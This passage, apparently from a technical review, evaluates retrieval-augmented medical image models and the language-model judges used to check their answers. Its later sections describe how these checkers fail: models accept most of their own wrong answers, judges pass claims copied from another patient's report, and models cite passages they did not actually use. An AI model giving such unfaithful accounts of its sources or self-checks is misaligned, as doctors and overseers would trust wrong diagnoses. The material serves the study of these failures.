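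Accuracy on the eye images is a poor measure of how much training improved the model. The accuracy, precision and recall that Xia and colleagues report for four untrained variants of LLaVA-Med-1.5 all imply that about 86% of the gold answers are "Yes". A program that always answered "Yes" would therefore be right about 86% of the time, close to the 87.12% that RULE reached and the 87.94% that MMed-RAG reached. The training did teach the model more than to say "Yes", because AUROC rose from 63.05 to 80.81 with MMed-RAG.

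Two further results suggest that familiarity with the questions played a part. On the eye images, RULE's training gave an accuracy of 84.81% with pairs made from yes-or-no questions, compared with 67.49% with pairs made from image descriptions and 67.96% with a mixture. In MMed-RAG, each of the three kinds of pair on its own raised the average score on IU-Xray from 68.99 to between 80 and 82, although they teach the model very different things. Using all three raised it to 85.58, so they probably do complement each other.

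As a better control, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on the gold answers with the same retrieved text in the prompt. Averaged over three question sets, preference tuning gave higher accuracy than this fine-tuning and lower rates on all three of their "disalignment" measures. Each kind of preference pair also reduced the mistake it was designed to correct. These results are the best evidence that the pairs teach a model something about using retrieved text.

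A model can still copy retrieved text even when retrieval spoils fewer of its answers. After all of this training, HeteroRAG still copied a sentence about heart failure word for word from another patient's report.

### New data and mismatched reports

Chen and colleagues also applied RULE and MMed-RAG to a newer model, Lingshu-7B, and tested them on the three question sets that have no training questions of their own. The table gives accuracy in percent.

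| | Radiology | Eye | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B, unchanged | 74.92 | 80.83 | 49.27 |
| Fine-tuned without retrieved text | 75.00 | 82.17 | 63.85 |
| RULE | 74.67 | 79.50 | 60.35 |
| MMed-RAG | 76.33 | 79.08 | 67.35 |
| HeteroRAG | 80.42 | 86.00 | 72.89 |

RULE had raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy by more than 8 points on every collection in its own paper. In this test, it did slightly worse than the unchanged model on radiology and eye images, and on pathology it did worse than fine-tuning without any retrieved text. MMed-RAG gained 1.4 points on radiology and lost 1.8 on eye images. With 1,200 questions, changes of one or two points could be due to chance, but no gain came close to those originally reported.

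HeteroRAG did much better, but its training isn't the only difference. It also retrieves documents and writes a separate query for each collection. When an embedding search replaced those queries, it did only about as well as MIRA, which also retrieves both reports and documents and scored 76.58%, 82.50% and 68.80%. Much of HeteroRAG's advantage therefore seems to depend on better searching.

The full HeteroRAG method also helped two other models on unfamiliar questions. LLaVA-Med-7B's score rose from 53.67% to 59.67% on radiology and from 56.83% to 68.42% on eye images. HuatuoGPT-V-7B, which started higher, gained 4.8 and 2.5 points, respectively.

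MMed-RAG's test on outside data was less convincing than the paper suggests. Accuracy on pathology questions rose from 59.65% to 62.88%. For written reports on eye images, one measure of shared wording rose from 17.11 to 22.64, but another fell from 20.05 to 14.98. These scores don't measure whether the reports contained fewer false findings.

Nobody seems to have tested any of the three trained models with mismatched retrieval. Their over-reliance figures come from ordinary search results. The noisy-image test is nearly the reverse, because the text is right and the image is wrong. A model that has learned to give less weight to a strange-looking image may still follow a fluent report of an effusion when the X-ray is normal.

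This is a real concern because the training pairs contain only the bad reports that the search returned, and a good search returns few reports that completely contradict the image. A builder could deliberately add reports with opposing findings to the training data, and keep a separate set of patients and reports for testing.

The test should compare the model before and after training, each time with no reports, with ordinary reports and with mismatched reports. Suppose that, before training, ordinary reports correct 45% of the errors the model makes without reports, and mismatched reports turn 40% of its correct answers into wrong ones. If training lowers the harm from mismatched reports to 10% and ordinary reports still correct about 45% of errors, the model has learned to distinguish good reports from bad ones. If both figures fall to 10%, it has mostly learned to ignore reports, and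 the builder could get the same protection by turning retrieval off.

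## Asking a language model whether the evidence supports the answer

Some copied diagnoses will get past any filter or training method, so developers may want to check each answer before a doctor relies on it. A radiologist could compare a few answers with the retrieved text, but not thousands a day. Developers therefore often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answer or the evidence for it.

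### From an answer to a score

A long answer can contain one dangerous mistake among several harmless sentences, and a single grade for the whole answer can hide it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking, tracing and correcting every claim separately. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each short enough to be simply right or wrong.
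2. The program pairs each claim with its evidence, which may be the passage that the answer cites or everything the search returned.
3. The judge reads the claim and the evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, apply this to written answers to medical questions. They store each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "may cause" and "GI bleeding". For an answer with n claims, they calculate

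faithfulness = (number of supported claims) / n

hallucination rate = (number of contradicted claims) / n

If the evidence supports two of four claims, contradicts one and leaves one open, faithfulness is 0.5 and the hallucination rate is 0.25. The hallucination rate counts only contradicted claims, so it leaves out invented statements that the evidence never mentions, which are classed as open.

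The result can depend heavily on what is counted in the last step. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It tests whether the sources a model cites support its statements. They used it on seven models, with 800 common medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

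The same verdicts can therefore be reported as a problem with about 30% of statements or about 50% of responses. The two figures also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement had a 30% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. GPT-4o's responses were fully supported slightly more than half the time. If a developer reports only the share of supported statements, doctors can't tell how often a whole answer is safe to use.

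### The effusion question, judged from text

Suppose a patient's X-ray shows clear lungs. The search returns another patient's report, which mentions "blunting of the left corner" and a "small left pleural effusion". It also returns a textbook passage explaining that fluid blunts the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The model answers, "The left corner is blunted, which is a sign of fluid, so there is a small left pleural effusion."

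| Claim | Matching text | Verdict from the text alone | What can settle the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left corner is blunted | Reference report | Supported | This patient's X-ray |
| Blunting is a sign of fluid | Textbook passage | Supported | The passage |
| There is a small left effusion | Reference report | Supported | This patient's X-ray, read with the help of the passage |

The answer is wrong, even though it gets a perfect faithfulness score of 3/3. The judge matched the words accurately, but both the claims and the evidence leave out which patient they describe.

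Taking the report away doesn't fully solve the problem. The passage establishes only a conditional statement: if the corner is blunted, there may be fluid. A judge that reads the passage next to the claim "there is a small left effusion" may accept it because the passage links the sign with the disease. But the conclusion follows only if this patient's corner really is blunted, and no textbook can establish that. (Even then it isn't certain, because old scarring can blunt the corner too.)

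*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. The reference report exists and its wording supports the claim, but it is inadequate because it describes the wrong patient.

A builder can reduce this problem by mentioning the patient in every claim, such as "the patient in this X-ray has a small left effusion", and by labelling each piece of evidence as a reference report, a document or the patient's own record. The program can then apply a fixed rule that a reference report never counts as support for a claim about this patient. Under that rule, the text supports only one of the three claims, and the program passes the other two to a person or model that can read the X-ray.

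That could be a judge with image input. It is best asked "Is the left corner blunted?" without seeing the answer or the report, since either could influence its reading. It still has to detect a small change at the edge of the image, the same task the answering model got wrong.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation when training text-only models to reason about medical questions. Its judge uses one checklist for whether the model examined the evidence for relevance and support, and another for whether it applied the evidence to the patient's circumstances. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.5 on the first and 46.2 on the second, and all six versions of the smaller Qwen3 models also scored lower on the second. The checklists contain different items, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Separate scores still make it possible to notice when a model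 applies a sound passage to the wrong patient.

### What HeteroRAG's judge is asked

Chen and colleagues used Lingshu-32B as a judge for a narrower task, grading the search queries used to train HeteroRAG's query generator. The judge's prompt contains the image, the question, the gold answer and the retrieved documents. The model must reason step by step in no more than 100 words, then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the documents support the gold answer.

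Medical researchers judged 500 of these items using the same instructions. Lingshu-32B's answers matched theirs on 83.6% of the items, with an F1 of 0.855. These figures imply that both answered "yes" on about 242 items and "no" on about 176, and that they disagreed on 82. The paper doesn't report how many of the 82 were wrong "yes" answers from Lingshu-32B, which would be useful to know because each one makes the query generator learn from a query that found nothing helpful.

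An accuracy of 83.6% may be good enough for sorting training queries, where some errors will average out. It doesn't show that Lingshu-32B can check a diagnosis, because the prompt doesn't include the answering model's reply, so the reply can't affect the verdict.

Lingshu-32B judges whether the documents support the gold answer, so its verdict doesn't show whether they support the answering model's reply. Suppose the gold answer is "Yes", there is an effusion, and the documents describe its signs well. Lingshu-32B outputs "yes" even if the answering model replies "No", against the evidence. Now suppose the gold answer is "No", but the retrieved text describes only effusions. Lingshu-32B outputs "no" even if the answering model copies the text and replies "Yes", a wrong answer that the text fully supports.

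Nobody has a gold answer for a new patient, so in daily use the judge would have to check the model's own answer instead. Its accuracy might then fall below 83.6%, because the task would be harder. The gold answer gives the correct reading of the image, so a judge that has it only needs to check whether the documents fit, and could often do this without the image.

Chen and colleagues also used this judge only on documents, not on reference reports, so its accuracy on the 500 items doesn't show whether it would reject a report about a different patient.

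Another weakness is that Lingshu-32B wrote the queries whose results it judged. If it wrongly associates a sign with a disease, it may write a query based on that association and then accept the retrieved passage. Having the gold answer should prevent some of these mistakes, and the researchers' check would catch others, but neither would identify useful searches that Lingshu-32B never tried. If all six of its queries for a collection missed the most useful sign, the query generator never received an example of a better query. A builder could have a different model write some of the queries and compare how many of each model's queries find support.

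### Sorting the errors

Chen and colleagues also had Lingshu-32B explain the finished system's wrong answers. Its prompt includes the wrong answer and all the retrieved reports and documents, and it must choose exactly one of four causes.

| Cause | Meaning | Average share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The text lacks the evidence needed for the gold answer | 28.96% |
| Visual limit | The question needs finer visual detail than the model can perceive | 6.30% |
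| Failure to integrate | Text and image are both clear, but the model didn't combine them or was misled | 63.36% |
| Other | Anything else | 1.38% |

The shares are averages over the three question sets, so pathology, with 93 errors, counts as much as radiology, with 235. They therefore differ slightly from shares calculated from all 496 errors together.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from finding the evidence to combining it with the image. They may be right, but they report no human check of the sorting, which assigns each wrong answer one of four explanations. The check on 500 items covered only a yes-or-no question about documents, so it doesn't show whether the sorting is accurate.

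The definition of retrieval failure depends on what counts as evidence. In the tissue example from the same paper, Chen and colleagues accepted a passage as further support for "lobular" because it mentioned a cancer with that word in its name. If Lingshu-32B applied an equally loose standard, it would have recorded too few retrieval failures and too many failures to integrate.

A deeper problem with the category for failures to integrate is that Lingshu-32B can't establish whether the text misled the model. Text misleads a model only if the model would have done better without it. Lingshu-32B's prompt contains only the answer given with the text, so any judgment about the answer without it is a guess.

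Comparing Chen and colleagues' radiology runs with and without retrieval, question by question, would show, without a judge or guesswork, which of the 178 radiology errors in this category the retrieved text caused and which it failed to prevent.

### Adding a second source of facts

A judge that checks claims only against the retrieved text will also accept a misleading claim if the text leaves out important information. Ji and colleagues give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The retrieved text didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children, and the text judge gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported.

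MedRAGChecker therefore also looks up claims in a medical knowledge graph. The graph gave the aspirin claim a score of only 0.05. To combine a text score p with a graph score s, Ji and colleagues use

logit(P) = β logit(p) + (1 − β) logit(s), with logit(x) = log( x / (1 − x) )

where P is the combined score and β is the weight of the text. In this example P was 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, so the graph counted for nearly three times as much as the text. The program then correctly marked the claim as unsupported.

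A graph can also produce false alarms, because a true claim gets a low score if the graph has no link between a drug and one of its real side effects. Ji and colleagues therefore combine the scores only when s is below 0.3 and p is above 0.7, and otherwise use the text score alone. This rule applied to 12.3% of the claims they could link to the graph.

Ji and colleagues compared two graphs. DRKG, a graph for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims, while BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The reported hallucination rate was 29.2% with text alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. They attribute the difference to coverage.

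This comparison is weak evidence that missing links cause false contradictions, though the explanation is plausible. The two graphs used different scoring methods, and only BioPortal had the rule that limits when the scores are combined. The averages are also puzzling. With text alone, the rates for the paper's three answering models were between 14.6% and 24.3%, so their average can't be 29.2%. For one of them, Med-Qwen2-7B, adding DRKG cut the rate from 20.7% to 10.4%, the opposite of the reported effect.

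The human check has a similar problem. Ji and colleagues report how often people agreed with each verdict when the verdicts with and without the graph differed, which they define as one method marking a claim as supported and the other not. People agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. A person can agree with only one of the two verdicts on each claim, so these percentages shouldn't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 133%. The comparison must therefore include other claims, which makes the gain of 6.4 points hard to interpret.

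A knowledge graph, like a textbook, can show that pleural effusion is a known complication of heart failure, but it has no entry for the patient in the X-ray. The claim "this patient has a small left effusion" would either match nothing or match only a general fact about effusions.

The choice of checker also affects the score. On one set of consumer health questions, MedRAGChecker labeled 8.6% of claims as contradicted, while RAGChecker, an earlier general-purpose tool, labeled 19.5% as contradicted in the same answers. Ji and colleagues mark the lower rate as the better result. It would be for a system that writes answers, but a checker may have a lower rate only because it missed more errors. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same checker.

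### When the answer isn't in the retrieved text

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) combines a judge with a separate test of the search. It first checks whether any of the three retrieved passages contains the gold answer, either in the same words or in a sentence with a similar meaning. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, then scores from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answer follows the passages, and a score of at least 0.7 counts as high.

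They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 59 questions about preventive care guidelines. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

| | Answer follows the passages | Answer doesn't follow the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer found in the passages | "Effective use": 29 (49.2%) | "Information blindness": 5 (8.5%) |
| Gold answer not found | "Lucky guess": 20 (33.9%) | "Correct rejection": 5 (8.5%) |

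The model answered about 42 of the 59 questions correctly (71%), but the passages contained the gold answer for only 34 (57.6%). At least eight of its correct answers therefore came without the gold answer in the passages. A builder would miss this by looking only at the judge's average score for following the passages, which was 0.84 and would normally suggest a well-grounded system.

The name "lucky guess" is misleading, though. Sivakumar and colleagues describe these answers as correct, but they sort them only by what the search found and the judge's score, not by whether they were correct. Based on the totals, anywhere from three to all 20 of the "lucky guesses" could have been right.

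Some of these answers may not have been guesses either. The model may have used the evidence properly if the answer was spread over two passages, or worded so differently that the program failed to match it. Alternatively, the judge may have given a high score to an answer that the passages didn't support. A person could check by reading 20 answers and their passages in an afternoon.

If the patient in the effusion question does have a small left effusion, and a reference report mentions one in another patient, the program finds the gold answer in the text. The model repeats it, the judge gives a high score, and the result counts as "effective use". If the patient's lungs are clear, the same report and reply count as a "lucky guess", although the reply is wrong. The method is informative when the retrieved text can properly answer the question, as a guideline can. For reference reports, a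 builder would first need to exclude text about other patients from the search for the gold answer.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Even a perfect support verdict establishes only that a citation is correct, in the sense that Wallat and colleagues use, and not that it is faithful, because the model may not have used the evidence. (Ji and colleagues' "faithfulness" score measures only support, so Wallat and colleagues would call it correctness.)

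How a system adds citations affects how far readers can trust them. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations are unfaithful by design, since the documents did not influence the answer. Other systems read the documents first and then write the answer and citations together, so the citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

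Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by planting words in the evidence:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it didn't cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage.

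In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still available.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates could overstate how often citations are unfaithful, because the planted words make the altered passage look a little more like real support, so moving the citation isn't entirely unreasonable. They could also understate it, because a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful if the model already knew the answer.

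Their control runs show that such a test can be very misleading. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited the passage every time, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the citations were unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues reported rates without such a control and used a much larger model, so their figure of up to 57% isn't directly comparable with the 14%.

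Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully overall, and the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers may therefore make a medical system more accurate without making its citations more reliable.

A builder could adapt the test to reference reports. If a draft correctly reports an effusion and cites "Case 1", the builder can copy four words from the draft's sentence about the effusion into Case 3, a report about a broken rib, and run the model again. If the citation moves to Case 3, it depends on shared wording, and a doctor shouldn't take it as a sign of where the finding came from.

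### Removing or replacing the evidence

The most direct way to find out whether a model used a passage is to remove it. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) did this with general-knowledge questions that require facts from more than one passage. For each question, they removed one retrieved passage, replaced it with an unhelpful one on a related subject, or duplicated it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

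| | Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5 | 69 |
| One passage removed | 28.5 | 48 |
| One passage replaced | 27.0 | 49 |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5 | 67 |

Qwen-3 8B got 22% right with no passages, so removing a single passage took away most of the benefit of retrieval. Where possible, Jain and Vedam removed a passage that was listed as used in the model's output and as necessary in the question set, so the result doesn't show that every passage matters this much.

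A verdict that a passage supports an answer doesn't establish that the answer depended on the passage, as the results for GPT-5.2 show. If removing a passage never turned a wrong answer into a right one, then 48 of the 69 correct answers didn't depend on the removed passage. GPT-5.2 may have known the answer or found it in another passage. A judge could still correctly find that the removed passage supports the answer in all 69 cases.

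Replacing the text of a single passage keeps the prompt at about the same length, so a change in the answer is less likely to come from a shorter input.

Some changes don't affect whether the answer is right. Jain and Vedam also asked the models to list the passages they had used and to state their confidence from 0 to 1. They combined these into a measure of how much the model's response changed,

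D = 0.5 J + 0.3 A + 0.2 |c − c′|

where J is 1 minus the share of passages that the two lists have in common, A is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and c and c′ are the two confidence values. Suppose a model first lists two reports and says "Yes" with a confidence of 0.9. After the builder removes one report, it lists only the other and says "Yes" with a confidence of 0.5. Then J is 0.5, A is 0, and D is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33.

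The confidence part of D could be useful for a diagnosis, because a model that becomes much less sure without another patient's report was probably relying on it. The list of passages is less informative. A model can't list a passage that has been removed, so removing one it had listed automatically raises D. The lists also depend on the model reporting its own sources accurately, which citation tests give reason to doubt.

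Removing one passage at a time can miss evidence that the model used. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two necessary passages, and removed each passage separately and then both together. Average F1, which here measures the words shared with the correct answer, fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed one passage and by 0.493 when they removed both. For seven of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the model fail.

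Reference reports are especially likely to cause this problem, because a search for similar X-rays often returns several reports of the same disease. If three reports all mention an effusion, removing one leaves two, and the answer will probably stay "Yes". The builder could then wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Reports that mention the same finding have to be removed together.

Support and use can then be read side by side:

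| | Answer changes when the text is removed | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports the answer | The model probably used it | The model may not have needed it |
| Text doesn't support the answer | The text probably distracted the model | The text probably had little effect |

The top left cell, where the retrieved text agrees with the answer and the model relied on it, is the ideal result in a system that retrieves guidelines. It is worrying when the text is a reference report, because that report describes another patient. A language model judge would still pass the answer.

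Jain and Vedam say their results show sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than strict causation, because changing the passages also changes the prompt's length, its mix of text and how the model distributes its attention. Repeat runs and neutral text would help here too. Their experiments also used only text, and no one seems to have published the same tests for a medical model given an X-ray.

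Rerunning the model with reports removed would take little computing. One or more of three reference reports can be removed in seven ways. At the 1.4 seconds per answer that Chen and colleagues measured for HeteroRAG, all seven runs would take about ten seconds. A developer could run this check on every positive diagnosis and send the case to a radiologist when removing reports makes the diagnosis disappear.

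## Checking the judge

A judge makes mistakes, so a developer has to measure them before relying on its verdicts. Usually, experts grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer compares their verdicts with the judge's. The experts should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they need the patient's image as well as the text. Without the image, they might accept an effusion copied from another patient's report, as the judge did.

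### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. It can be high even for a useless judge. If the experts find that the evidence supports 90% of the answers in a sample, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

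κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, a is the share of answers that the experts accept, and b is the share that the judge accepts. The term pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the judge that accepts everything, a is 0.9 and b is 1, so pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9 and kappa is 0.

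*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models as judges. It compares raw agreement with experts in 13 of these, finding a range of 0.66 to 0.96, and kappa in ten, finding a range of 0.59 to 0.88. One dataset had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59, a gap the review attributes to one rating being much more common than the others. But the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, roughly what a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers would give. Even on a balanced sample, then, much of an 80% agreement could be due to chance.

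How often the judge agrees with experts also depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Kappa doesn't distinguish between accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one. The 83.6% agreement reported for HeteroRAG's judge works out to a kappa of about 0.67, yet its rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from 0% to 32%. A developer therefore needs two separate rates:

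false acceptance rate = unsupported answers accepted / all unsupported answers

false rejection rate = supported answers rejected / all supported answers

Many papers call the first of these the "false positive rate", which is confusing in medicine. If a judge accepts the wrong answer "No effusion", the verdict is a false positive but the diagnosis is a false negative.

### Correcting the reported support rate

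Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported answers and 40% of unsupported ones, and reports that 80% of 1,000 answers are supported. If s is the true share of supported answers, then

0.95s + 0.40(1 − s) = 0.80

which gives s = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Unsupported | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

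Of the 800 accepted answers, 109 (about one in seven) are unsupported. The judge has a raw agreement of 85.5% and a kappa of 0.60, which would put it just inside the range that Li and colleagues found in published studies.

The general formula is

true support = (reported support − f) / (t − f)

where t is the share of supported answers that the judge accepts and f is its false acceptance rate. The difference t − f measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 0.55 here, and would be 0 for a judge that ignored the evidence. It also shrinks every comparison between systems. If a developer raises true support from 50% to 90%, this judge reports a rise from 67.5% to 89.5%, which is 22 points instead of 40.

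The correction depends on accurate estimates of t and f. If experts grade 200 random answers from this system, about 55 will be unsupported. A false acceptance rate f of 40% measured on 55 answers has a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 53%, so the true share of supported answers could be from 64% to 78%, even if t is known exactly. Both rates also have to be measured on answers like the ones the judge will grade in use, because a judge may be much worse at catching one model's errors than another's.

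### Models that check their own answers

Using the same model to write an answer and judge it is convenient. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models, including MedGemma-1.5-4B and Lingshu-7B, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation and had to mark the answer correct or incorrect. The models received no retrieved text.

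On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so the gap between the two rates, t − f, was only about 0.10. With a gap that small, a ten-point increase in the share of right answers would raise the pass rate by about one point.

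Most of the errors were false acceptances, and the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. No single type of question explains this. Jin and colleagues sorted the questions into seven types, such as identifying anatomy or classifying a disease, and the false acceptance rates overlapped widely across types.

Whether the judge had written the answer mattered more. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers, with no label showing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed, the researchers found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

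Part of this may be a general preference for familiar wording. On a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference for a model's own answers was 7.1 points stronger when they were wrong. But Gemma-4-E4B, at 26 points, raised that average a lot, and three of the six models showed no clear extra preference for their own errors, including MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to use a different model as the judge and to measure the judge's false acceptance rate on the answering model's real mistakes.

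When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they corrected only 125 of 1,503 errors. About three quarters of the new answers repeated the original mistake or were compatible with it. Marking the relevant part of the image, or cropping the image to it, didn't clearly improve the verdicts either.

In another test, five of the models judged answers to simple questions, such as whether the centre of a marked box was left or right of the middle of the image. Giving them the coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts only from 48% to 57%, with unreadable verdicts counted as failures. So these models often failed to apply a relevant fact they had been given.

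In the same paper, Jin and colleagues also used a text-only judge to mark answers right or wrong by comparing them with the gold answers. An expert checked 100 of its comparisons and agreed with 98 (kappa 0.96). Matching two short texts is much easier than checking a claim against an image, so this result is no evidence of how well a judge would do the harder task.

### What MirageCheck changes

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, rechecks each answer that the model has accepted:

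1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, which produces a rival answer.
2. Without the image, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about something visible.
3. With the image but neither answer, it answers that question.
4. Without the image, it reads this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports.
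5. The program keeps the acceptance only if the model picks the original answer.

If the first answer is "small left effusion" and the rival is "no effusion", the question in step 2 could be whether the left corner of the lung is sharp or blunted.

MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%. A second set of averages in the paper puts the reduced rate at 39.5%. MirageCheck also made the models reject more good answers. On the PMC-VQA question set, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Rejecting the same number of answers at random made the verdicts less accurate overall, so MirageCheck does more than make the judge stricter. However, it is slow because it needs about nine model calls per answer.

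Even with MirageCheck, the judge is still weak. In one test, the models initially got about 41% of the questions right. At that accuracy, and with the average rates above, about 45% of the answers that pass an ordinary check would be right, compared with 50% of those that pass MirageCheck. When the models used the judge's feedback to revise their answers over five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the feedback no longer did harm but barely improved the answers.

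### Answers that contradict the image

Larger models can be much better at detecting a mismatch between an answer and an image, but not all of them are. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 judges score answers to questions about general images from 1 to 10. They then changed part of the input so that the answer no longer fitted, and measured how far each judge lowered its score:

sensitivity = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

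where y is the original score and ŷ is the new one. A drop from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5, and a drop to the minimum score gives 1.

| | Unrelated image | Black image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

All four judges lowered their scores sharply when the question was wrong, so o3 and GPT-5.1 were able to give low scores, but they didn't do so reliably when the image was wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an unrelated image is easy to detect, so even a sensitivity of 0.96 on this test doesn't show that a judge would catch a falsely reported effusion.

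Park, Choi and colleagues tested smaller contradictions in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They took correct answers about general images and changed only a visual detail, such as a colour, number or position, leaving the reasoning fluent. Two judges with 7 billion parameters then compared each correct answer with its altered version. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct one in 30.5% of comparisons, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B in 23.5%.

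The researchers also asked the judges directly about the visual detail. In more than half of the failed comparisons, the judge answered correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that the judge often had the right information from the image and still followed the text of the answer it was judging. Training Flex-Judge on examples of this kind reduced its error rate to 14.3%.

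This is another reason to ask the judge about the image before it sees the answer, as step 3 of MirageCheck does, though the benefit may be modest. When Jin and colleagues let the model see both answers during that step, false acceptance rose by only about three points.

### Does a higher pass rate mean better judging?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, built a training set that pairs medical images with descriptions of marked regions, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each description fitted its region. On chest X-rays, the judge sometimes rejected good descriptions because it confused left and right. By convention, these images show the patient's right side on the left. Adding one instruction that stated this convention raised the judge's pass rate from 88.95% to 97.22% on items that mentioned a side.

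A higher pass rate doesn't prove that the judge got better, because a judge that accepts everything has a pass rate of 100%. Suppose 950 of 1,000 descriptions are correct. A judge that passes 972 of them must have accepted at least 22 incorrect ones. The improvement is probably real here, since expert outlines determined the regions and an automatic rule had already checked the stated positions. But Zhang and colleagues report only pass rates, so we can't tell whether the judge also accepted more incorrect descriptions.

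A developer could test whether the judge applies the convention properly by swapping "left" and "right" in the same descriptions. A judge that does should pass nearly all the originals and reject nearly all the swapped versions. If it passes 97% of both, the instruction has only made it more lenient.

Zhang and colleagues also had three trained annotators check each item in the finished test set, which covers several kinds of image. A majority accepted only 78% of items that had passed all the automatic checks. Most of the rejected descriptions were ambiguous, often because the image contained many similar cells.

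### Findings that the text doesn't mention

A judge also needs a rule for findings that a description doesn't mention. For example, if a description of an X-ray doesn't mention an effusion, the rule determines whether it counts as support for the statement "No pleural effusion". Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, showed that the choice of rule can change how much a model seems to have improved.

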